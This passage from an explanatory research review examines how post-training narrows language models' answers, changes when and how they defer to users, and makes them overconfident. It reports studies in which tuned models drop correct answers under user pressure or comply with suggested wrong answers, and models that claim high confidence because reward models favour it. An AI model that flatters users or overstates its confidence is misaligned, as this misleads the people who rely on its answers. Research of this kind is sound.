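SFT caused the largest loss of variety in every row. Preference tuning removed a good deal of the remaining variety from OLMo 3 Instruct and from the poems, but almost none from OLMo 3 Think, and it slightly widened the spread of survey answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data. The Think version was trained on worked reasoning from only two teacher models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and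 regained some variety through SFT on more mixed data.

Other work places the loss of diversity after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After tuning, the answers to 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT does not inherently narrow answers, and can make them more or less varied depending on the model and data.

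Human raters' taste for familiar text can't be the direct cause of all the narrowing under DPO in these results, because both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 got much of their preference data from AI judges or from a fixed choice of teacher models. AI judges may share that taste, but the HelpSteer test doesn't show that they do.

Reward maximisation does not always narrow answers much. Experimental versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety. Their rewards may explain this. A program that checks a sum gives every correct solution the same score, so the reweighting formula leaves the relative probabilities of correct solutions unchanged.

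Some of the lost variety came from bad answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct replies, 38% of the narrowing remained on a set of coding problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, the final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Whose typical answer?

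A model whose answers have narrowed may be giving the base model's most likely answer, the public's most common one or someone else's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with the American public in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 questions from Pew opinion polls. For each option, they compared the model's probability with the share of people who chose it, both overall and in 60 demographic groups.

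OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option. People rarely agree that much, even within one political party. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models answered most like liberal, well-educated and high-income people. But a tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models.

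The tuned model text-davinci-003 matched every political group less well than the base model davinci did, because it tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer and no group is that unanimous. The gap was smallest for liberals, whose similarity score was 0.721 with the tuned model and 0.774 with the base model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For very conservative people, the scores were 0.661 and 0.772. On contentious topics, the tuned model came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates. For example, it gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, a level of support he didn't have even among Democrats.

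The choice of training examples can explain a change in a model's most likely answer, which the typicality formula can't do unless the true reward differs between answers. In *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on two different datasets gave the same base model contrasting views on immigration, and later preference tuning on a standard dataset barely changed them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even where the base model had favoured the other.

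Favoring a single answer helps a model predict people's responses when they mostly agree, but makes its predictions worse when they are divided. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how people had answered questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than assuming that all options are equally popular. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on the questions where people agreed most. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.94), and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than their base versions.

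Hu and colleagues used the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so differences between them could come from the method of asking as well as the training. The comparison may even understate the narrowing, because tuned models can often describe a wider range of answers than they produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models that should have chosen evenly among options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use this ability to describe a range by asking for five replies with their probabilities. After DPO, that request recovered about 67% of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24% for an ordinary request.

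Base models don't reproduce public opinion perfectly either. In Ziaei's study, the base model's answers varied more than real people's, with a standard deviation 1.22 times as large. SFT cut the ratio to 0.59, so the answers then varied too little, and it raised accuracy in predicting individual answers by less than one percentage point. Further training on the survey itself raised accuracy to 57.9%, but the answers for Nigeria then had only 11% of the real spread, compared with 70–87% for the Western, industrialised countries. A researcher using such a model would think Nigerians agree much more than they do.

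### How narrowing and flattery fit together

A model's most likely answer depends on the prompt. Tuning can narrow the replies to the neutral sugar question onto one answer, and the replies to the same question after "I think the answer is B" onto another. The starting probabilities below are invented, and the tuned ones are calculated from them using the typicality formula with an exponent of 4, assuming that all answers earn the same true reward.

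| Prompt | Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Before tuning | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| | After tuning | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| User suggests B | Before tuning | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| | After tuning | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

After tuning, nearly everyone who asks neutrally gets C, while most people who suggest B get B. Suggesting B raised its probability by 25 percentage points before tuning and 68 afterwards. Nothing in the reward favoured flattery. The starting model already tended slightly to agree when the user suggested B, and narrowing magnified this tendency.

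Narrowing favors whichever answer leads after the user's suggestion, so it can also protect against flattery. If C had still led B by 0.55 to 0.30 at that point, the same exponent would have cut the share of B replies from 30% to 8%.

Real models show the same combination of narrow answers and deference to users. The DPO step that reduced OLMo 3 Instruct's variety also made it quicker to abandon correct answers in Blank and colleagues' test, though much of that change may be due to the choice of teachers rather than to narrowing. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which gave very one-sided answers to the Pew questions, also agreed strongly with users in the 2023 test of OpenAI's models.

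Enough one-sided training might eventually make a model too rigid to flatter. As Dierking and colleagues trained their models further, the models increasingly chose the trained side even when told to answer from the opposite one, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Extra training on that skill alone restored much of their flexibility and left their default answers largely unchanged, so a developer can adjust flexibility and default answers separately. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used lopsided training data, however. The released assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested readily moved toward a user's suggestion, so they were evidently much less rigid.

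## Why studies of the same models disagree about the stage

Studies of many of the same open models disagree about the training stage at which sycophancy appears. Yao and colleagues report that base models rarely drop an answer when a user objects, while Huang and Cai found that most of the models they tested did so before post-training. Other groups disagree about whether base models follow a user's suggestions at all. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure sycophancy. They apply different kinds of pressure and use different prompt formats, and most count changed answers, which depend on more than how strongly the user influences the model.

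### Gap, push and flip

A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs the lead that its own answer started with. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. They show a model each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and compare the probabilities of the options:

gap = ln p(model's own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

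push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The model's own answer is the one it gives to the question alone. Its firmness is the gap in likelihood between that answer and the suggested option when the prompt doesn't include the suggestion. The model flips when the suggested option becomes its most likely answer, which requires a push at least as large as that gap.

On the sugar question, the gap between C and B was 0.9 before tuning and 3.5 in the sharpened model. Suppose a parent's "I think the answer is B" lowers that gap by 1.5 in the untuned model and by 3.0 in the sharpened one. The untuned model's gap falls to −0.6, so its answer changes to B. The sharpened model's gap falls to 0.5, so its answer remains C, even though the parent's remark lowered its gap by twice as much.

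The table applies the same two pushes to five invented questions, the second of which is the sugar question.

| Question | Base model's gap | With suggestion | Tuned model's gap | With suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The tuned model gives up an answer with a gap of 2.0, which the base model would have kept. Counting flips would still suggest that tuning made the model less sycophantic, because the base model flips on three questions and the tuned model on one. To compare the models at equal firmness, Yao and colleagues sort the questions each model gets right into fifths by the size of the gap.

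Even this comparison can mislead, because tuning may enlarge all of a model's log-odds. If tuning doubled them, as the typicality formula does with an exponent of 2, the gap and the push would both double and no answer would change. A larger push alone therefore does not show that a model has become more deferential. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reduces this problem by dividing each model's shifts by the spread of its own gaps.

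### Tuned models hold their answers more firmly

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model, so the five lineages cover four base models. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and the factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had used. For each question, the researchers tried 40 sentences that named an option, each once with the correct letter and once with a wrong one.

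Post-training increased every model's median lead, meaning the gap between its most likely answer and the second most likely, by a factor of between 2 and 20. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the datasets and by at most 17 on TruthfulQA. Size mattered much less than post-training. The Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters had a smaller lead than the tuned one with 8 billion. A given suggestion pushed a model by a similar amount whether its lead was small or large, so the lead largely determined which answers flipped. With their larger leads, the tuned models flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

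De Marez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 56 models from six families, ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had one correct option and one plausible wrong one, and the prompt gave a social reason to choose the wrong one. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, and a majority opinion flipped 21%. Fewer than 1% flipped when users said who they were, for example a professor, but didn't endorse an answer.

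To compare a base model with its tuned version, they split the difference in the correct answer's lead under pressure into two parts:

difference under pressure = difference in starting lead + difference in shift

In the sugar example, the tuned model ends 1.1 ahead of the base model. It gains 2.6 from its larger starting lead and loses 1.5 because the parent moves it further. Across the real models, tuning helped mainly by raising the starting lead. Small models sometimes flipped more often after tuning, while large ones usually flipped less often. Sensitivity to pressure rose slightly with size in base models and fell with size in tuned models.

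This firmness protects wrong answers from correction as well as right ones from bad suggestions. Making a model more confident also doesn't reliably stop it from following wrong suggestions. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) altered models' internal activity along a direction associated with confidence. Higher confidence went with fewer switches to the suggested wrong answer in seven of 13 settings and more switches in the other six. One possible reason is that an intervention that raises confidence can also strengthen the suggestion's influence.

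### Deference in base models

All the base models that Yao and colleagues tested moved toward the suggested option, but how far depended on who suggested it. A professor who specialised in the topic had more influence than a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted on an answer had more influence than the professor. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons to test in base models and their released descendants. Across the lineages and datasets, the same source had more influence in both models in 196 of 200 cases, so the models had evidently learned whom to follow before post-training.

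Much of base models' shift toward the suggested option occurs without deference to anyone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, probably because a letter becomes more likely once it has appeared in the prompt. Beyond this effect, a statement from the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the suggested option by 2.7. A statement from the unreliable stranger added almost nothing.

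In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor and the user, as sources, added two to four units. Tuning therefore kept the ranking of sources but widened the gaps between them, though some of that widening may come from the general sharpening of probabilities. The models built on Llama 3.1 stayed close to their base.

Trusting a professor more than an unreliable stranger is sensible and hardly flattery, but following an insistent user over the professor is harder to defend. Larger base models gave experts relatively more weight. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the user's plain opinion outweighed the professor's at 7 billion parameters, but the reverse was true at 72 billion.

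### Capitulation after an answer

Yao and colleagues tested capitulation by letting the model answer and then replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The OLMo 2 base model then stopped answering with a letter, which left three usable base models. These dropped almost none of the correct answers in the firmest fifth. At every other level of firmness they dropped at most 20%, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more of its loosely held answers.

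The tuned checkpoints gave in more often than their base models at equal firmness. Sharpening can't explain this difference, because it makes the most likely answer to a prompt more probable without replacing it. Released models dropped more than half of the least firm fifth of their answers and between 6% and 52% of the firmest fifth. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two lineages with published intermediate checkpoints, already gave in after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference tuning.

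Naming an alternative changed answers much more often. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I think the answer is B", tuned models switched to B on 61–100% of the questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Models often switched even on their firmest answers. OLMo 2 switched on every question in its firmest fifth at all three tuned stages, and Tülu 3 switched on between a third and three quarters of the questions in its firmest fifth, depending on the stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's view as evidence would keep its firmest answers more often. The released Qwen2.5 did keep them more often, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers but nearly all of its loosest.

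When the user named an alternative, Mistral's base model kept its firmest answers, but Llama 3.1's changed about half of its answers at every level of firmness. A base model that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it in response to a more specific objection.

Huang and Cai's test allowed only two verdicts, so an objection to one also pointed to the other. This may explain much of their disagreement with Yao and colleagues, whose base models held out less well on the dataset with two-option questions, even under a bare objection. Huang and Cai also wrote the first verdict for the model, so a model that dropped it may have been giving the verdict it would have chosen anyway. Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had chosen itself.

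### The effect of the chat format

The sharpest contradiction is between two papers with the same first author. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) tested base and tuned models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier wrong answer that the prompt attributed to the model. Llama 3.1's base model flipped its answer 11 times, and its tuned version about 5,950 times. The Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 base models flipped between 1% and 4% as often as their tuned versions. Only Qwen2.5's base model flipped more often than its tuned version.

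The paper concluded that alignment tuning, a broad term for training a model to behave as an assistant, largely creates this susceptibility. But it counted flips, and an answer could flip only if the model had answered correctly without the cue. The researchers also gave base models exactly the same prompts as tuned models. Tuned models are trained on a chat format that marks where each speaker's turn begins, while base models have had little or no training on it.

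Three of the five authors studied the problem again in October. Gupta and colleagues tested six pairs of models, both in the chat format and in plain text ending with an answer marker. They compared each pair only on questions that both models answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the percentage of those answers that changed to the wrong option with the cue.

| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat format: base | Chat format: tuned |
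|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In plain text, tuning clearly reduced flips in four of the six pairs, as one would expect if tuned models hold their answers more firmly. Flips increased in OLMo 2, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers scored the text the models wrote instead of their letter probabilities.

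In the chat format, tuning appears to make four of the models much more susceptible. But the base versions of those four answered only 11–16% of questions correctly in that format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers that a cue could change. The Qwen2.5 base models handled the format better and flipped often, which probably explains why Qwen2.5 was the exception in July. It doesn't explain everything, because the Llama base model also kept all 40 of the answers that could be compared in chat format. Those 40 questions are a small and unusual sample, though.

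Yao and colleagues also prompted base models in a chat format and found that the format made little difference. They began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which probably helped the base models respond with a letter.

The chat format also makes it harder to interpret a rise in deference at SFT. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading cues. They tested it in the chat format on 400 prompts with cues that had misled Meta's tuned version. The model they fine-tuned chose the suggested wrong option 86–94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had a similar effect.

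These rates include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and the briefly tuned models could answer fewer of the questions correctly. Still, the experiment suggests that a little training in the chat format is enough to bring out a tendency the base model already shows in plain text. A jump at SFT is therefore weak evidence that the training examples themselves favored deference.

### Inside the models before and after tuning

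Gupta and colleagues supported their July conclusion by measuring how well a base model's internal activations separated the questions on which the tuned model flipped from those on which it didn't. In four families, adding the cue to the prompt improved the separation by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For suggested answers alone, the average improvement was 0.17.

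This test depends on whether the base and tuned models yield on the same questions, and Huang and Cai found that they mostly don't, even when the base model yields a lot. A weak signal in the base model may therefore only mean that tuning changed which questions make the model yield, and it doesn't show that the base model lacks the tendency.

Direct interventions give stronger evidence of an early origin. They target attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a prompt to another. In their October paper, Gupta and colleagues took prompts on which a tuned model had flipped its answer and replaced the output of selected heads with what those heads produced on the same question without a cue. In three models, replacing eight selected heads reversed 69–92% of the flips, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

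They then copied the base model's weights for six such heads into Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. If tuning had built the tendency into those weights, restoring the old ones should have reduced it, but the checkpoint chose the suggested wrong option 81–82% of the time, compared with 80% before. They copied only some of each head's weights, and the heads still received input from the tuned model's other layers, so tuning could have changed how the model uses them.

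Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found evidence of such a change in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguished early attention heads that register the suggested answer from later heads that retrieve whichever answer the model gives. To tell them apart, they compared prompts containing a wrong suggestion with prompts where they only swapped the option letters, which changes the letter the model should retrieve without introducing anyone's opinion.

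Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same in the base and tuned models, as were nine of the ten later heads. Replacing a single head from the tuned model's ten strongest early heads reversed an average of 11.6% of the shift toward the wrong answer, compared with 5.1% for the same heads in the base model. The figures for the later heads were almost the same (11.8% and 11.7%). Tuning seems to have strengthened the response to a suggestion while barely changing ordinary answer retrieval. However, the base model read plain text and the tuned model read the chat format, so some of the difference could come from the format. The suggestion was also only "The answer is (B)", with no user to flatter.

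Chen and colleagues' results also support treating "Are you sure?" as a separate kind of pressure. When the user rejected an answer and named another, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a suggestion made before the answer. When the user only expressed doubt, four were the same. Several of the other six strongly represented the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. The two mechanisms may still overlap, because Gupta and colleagues reversed 44% of Llama's retractions and 75% of Gemma 2 2B's by replacing the heads they had linked to misleading cues. Neither study shows whether the heads specific to doubt already work this way in base models.

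### What the preference stage did to OLMo and Tülu 3

The effect of preference tuning itself is easier to compare across studies when they specify the pressure. The table covers the OLMo and Tülu 3 models. The Huang and Cai entry covers only OLMo 3 and describes the change over all of post-training.

| Study | Behaviour measured | Pressure | OLMo | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Dropping a correct answer | "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." | OLMo 2 7B: raised | Lowered |
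| Blank and colleagues | Dropping a correct answer | 11 objections that name no alternative | OLMo 3 7B: raised, 12% to 32% | Lowered slightly |
| Yang and colleagues | Abandoning a correct answer | A wrong answer with invented support | OLMo 3 7B: raised, 60.5% to 63.8% | Lowered, 50.9% to 45.1% |
| Huang and Cai | Dropping a moral verdict written for the model | An opposing opinion | OLMo 3 7B: Instruct lowered, Think raised | – |

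Three studies using different questions and objections found that capitulation fell at Tülu 3's preference stage and rose at OLMo's, so preference tuning probably doesn't have one fixed effect on capitulation. The effect depends on the recipe and on the behaviour measured. Yang and colleagues found that agreement with users' political and philosophical opinions rose at this stage in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

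The studies differ much more on the size of the change than on its direction. OLMo 3's capitulation rose by 20 percentage points in Blank and colleagues' test but by only 3 in Yang and colleagues'. In Yang and colleagues' test, naming a wrong answer already overturned most correct answers after SFT.

Blank and colleagues traced most of OLMo 3's rise to the pair of models that wrote its preferred and rejected answers. OLMo 2, an earlier model, had its own recipe, and Yao and colleagues could not tell which part of it caused that model's rise. Tülu 3 and Meta's own chat model are easier to compare because they share a base model. Meta's version dropped nearly all of its loosest answers when Yao and colleagues objected. Yet in Gupta and colleagues' October tests, misleading cues raised the probability of the wrong option by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's version than in the final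 Tülu 3. Two recipes applied to the same base can therefore produce different kinds of sycophancy.

Models can also become more susceptible to cues after preference tuning. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 taken after direct preference optimization (DPO) with checkpoints taken after the next and final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Cues had a stronger effect after the final stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the increase was between 4 and 12 percentage points in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, whose weights barely changed during reinforcement learning. Researchers who compare only the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint with the released model could therefore wrongly attribute the increase to preference tuning.

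Most of these tests require an immediate answer, which can reverse the apparent effect of a training stage. When Tülu 3 8B had to answer arithmetic questions immediately, a wrong suggestion overturned 79% of its correct answers after DPO and 90% after the final stage. When it could reason first, the rates were 19% and 1%. Reasoning helped less on knowledge questions, where the model can't recompute the answer, lowering the rate after the final stage only from 96% to 65%.

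## What the loss of calibration shows and does not show

A base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy. Post-training raises that confidence, often by a lot and without making the model right more often, so tuned models are usually overconfident.

Tuning can ruin a model's calibration without changing any of its answers, and most measurements of calibration use questions in which no user states a view, so this loss of calibration does not by itself show flattery. Flattery could still contribute, since a model that has learned to please people might stop showing its doubts. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, predicts that a model's confidence scores should get worse if sycophancy shifts the probabilities it gives to answers.

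### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common mistakes. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its calibration looked very poor, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests. Temperature controls how spread out or concentrated a model's probabilities are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. The researchers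 warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) documented the same kind of decline in calibration. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities. They then asked chatbots to state their confidence as a number. For comparison, they estimated each chatbot's probabilities by asking every question ten times and counting how often it gave its most common answer.

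On trivia questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14 by the counting method and 0.07 when it stated its confidence. GPT-4's fell from 0.08 to 0.02. On science exam questions, asking ChatGPT for a single confidence number lowered the error only from 0.26 to 0.23, but asking for four possible answers with a probability for each lowered it to 0.07. These chatbots evidently still had some information about which answers were doubtful, although it no longer showed in how often they gave each answer.

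### Overconfidence with the same answers

One simple explanation for the temperature repair would be that tuning raised every probability to the power 2.5, which a temperature of 2.5 would exactly undo. The table applies that exponent to three invented probabilities.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Raised to the power 2.5 | 0.279 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
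| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

As with the typicality formula, the modal answer stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like this one and its modal answer is right on 60 of them. Before tuning, its confidence of 0.60 matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. After tuning, its modal answers and accuracy are unchanged, but its confidence rises to 0.84 and its ECE to 0.24.

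Users might even benefit, because the model would give its best answer more often after tuning. If the second and third answers were also right as often as their original probabilities implied, a reply drawn at random would be right 46% of the time before tuning and 55% afterwards.

Good calibration doesn't rule out flattery either. If users attach a suggested answer to every question and 70% of their suggestions are right, a model that always repeats the suggestion with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, even though it flatters the user every time.

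If adjusting a tuned model's temperature restores its calibration, that does not prove that tuning left its answers unchanged. Adjusting the temperature keeps the tuned model's ranking of answers, so it could also restore calibration in a model that had moved to different answers and become too confident in them. To tell whether the answers changed, we would have to compare the model's answers before and after tuning, question by question.

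Temperature has also worked less well on more recent models. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried it on models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) and compared it with extra fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions with their correct answers. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the same exams.

| Model | After DPO | With adjusted temperature | After extra fine-tuning |
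|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Adjusting the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error, so uniform sharpening probably accounts for a large part of the error in these models, but not all of it. Tian and colleagues' results for Llama 2 also suggest that uniform sharpening isn't the full explanation. After RLHF, the model's confidence was generally a worse guide to which answers were right, whereas uniform sharpening would have left the ranking of answers by confidence nearly unchanged.

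Some of the remaining error may come from sensitivity to wording. A model can be almost certain of one answer, then almost certain of a different one when the question is rephrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing six replies to one wording with drawing one reply to each of six paraphrases. The spread of replies across paraphrases better predicted whether an answer was right. Sensitivity to wording is one possible link between overconfidence and deference, because a user's opinion also changes the wording of a prompt. But paraphrases don't express an opinion, so sensitivity to them isn't flattery.

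### Larger losses, and what merging recovers

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured much larger losses of calibration in seven pairs of base and released models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question, the base models' expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.07, and the released models' was between 0.33 and 0.66. Hu also led the SimBench study.

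In Gemma 3 12B, the ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53 while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. If the released model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about 93%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while the 12B model's accuracy barely changed, from 34.7% to 33.6%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found the same combination of higher confidence, worse calibration and little change in accuracy in three pairs of base and tuned models.

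Similar accuracy does not mean identical answers, since a model can gain as many correct answers as it loses. Hu and colleagues' attempt to repair the damage gives better evidence of whether the answers changed. They merged each base model with its released version, without further training, by setting every weight a fraction λ of the way from its base value to its released value. A λ of 0 gives the base model and a λ of 1 gives the released one. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 3 12B. The last column is the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum length.

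| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% |
| 1 (released) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% |

An equal mixture halved the ECE and was more accurate than either parent model. Adjusting the temperature could not have raised accuracy, because it never changes which answer is most probable. The mixture's most probable answer must therefore differ from the released model's on at least 4% of the questions. By the same reasoning, the drop from 42.4% to 39.8% means post-training changed at least 2.5% of the base model's answers. Both true figures could be much higher.

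So post-training did more to this model than sharpen its probabilities. But no user gave an opinion on these exam questions, and the changes could come from ordinary forgetting or from learning a new format.

Merging has drawbacks. At λ = 0.5, Gemma 3 12B's score for following instructions was well over a third lower than the released version's. Even at λ = 0.9, its safety score on a test of toxic text was 58, compared with 86 for the released model. The tradeoff was better for Llama 3.1 8B, where λ = 0.7 cut the ECE on GPQA from 0.32 to 0.07 and raised accuracy from 29% to 33%.

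### Which stage makes models overconfident

Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all training between the base model and the released model, so we can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning in their figures. The chat format, which distorted many comparisons of deference, could also have contributed to the loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested for this by giving six tuned models the same questions in plain text and in the chat format.

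The format mattered little. On MMLU, the tuned models' ECE in plain text was 0.13 higher on average than their base models', and the chat format added another 0.03. The plain-text increase varied widely between models and was only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B but 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B, so the loss of calibration probably depends on the tuning recipe.

In an earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did separate the stages, fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning generally harmed calibration, and more so with each pass through the data. Examples written by an OpenAI model did more harm than conversations written by volunteers, perhaps because they were less varied. Three subsequent rounds of reinforcement learning added no significant calibration error.

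This result suggests that preference tuning isn't needed to make a model overconfident, but it is weak evidence that preference tuning is harmless. Zhu and colleagues did the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They had found that LoRA limited the damage from SFT, so it may have done the same here. The preference data came from GPT-4's rankings, and the starting model was already overconfident.

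Preference tuning had a clearer effect on the confidence that models state in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared two SFT models with their preference-tuned versions, one tuned by reinforcement learning and the other by DPO. The SFT models used a range of scores, while the preference-tuned ones gave mostly high scores. This need not contradict Zhu and colleagues, who measured word probabilities, because a model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly by the other.

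Leng and colleagues traced the high scores to the reward models. They took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each reply. When two copies of the same reply differed only in that score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the reply was good or bad. A language model trained with such a reward model can get higher rewards by claiming to be sure, whether or not it is right.

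One of their two repairs retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence line, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a reply that scores one unit above average gains 0.8, and one that scores one unit below average loses 0.8. Both repairs reduced calibration error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with little loss of accuracy, and sometimes a gain. On school maths problems, retraining the reward model lowered Llama's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

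A preference for confident wording and a preference for agreement both reward something other than being right. But the preference for confidence does not favour the user's side, because a reply that firmly contradicts the user earns the same bonus for confidence as one that firmly agrees.

Xiao and colleagues offer another explanation. Tuning tends to turn raters' slight preferences into near-certainty, an effect called preference collapse. They argue that this effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

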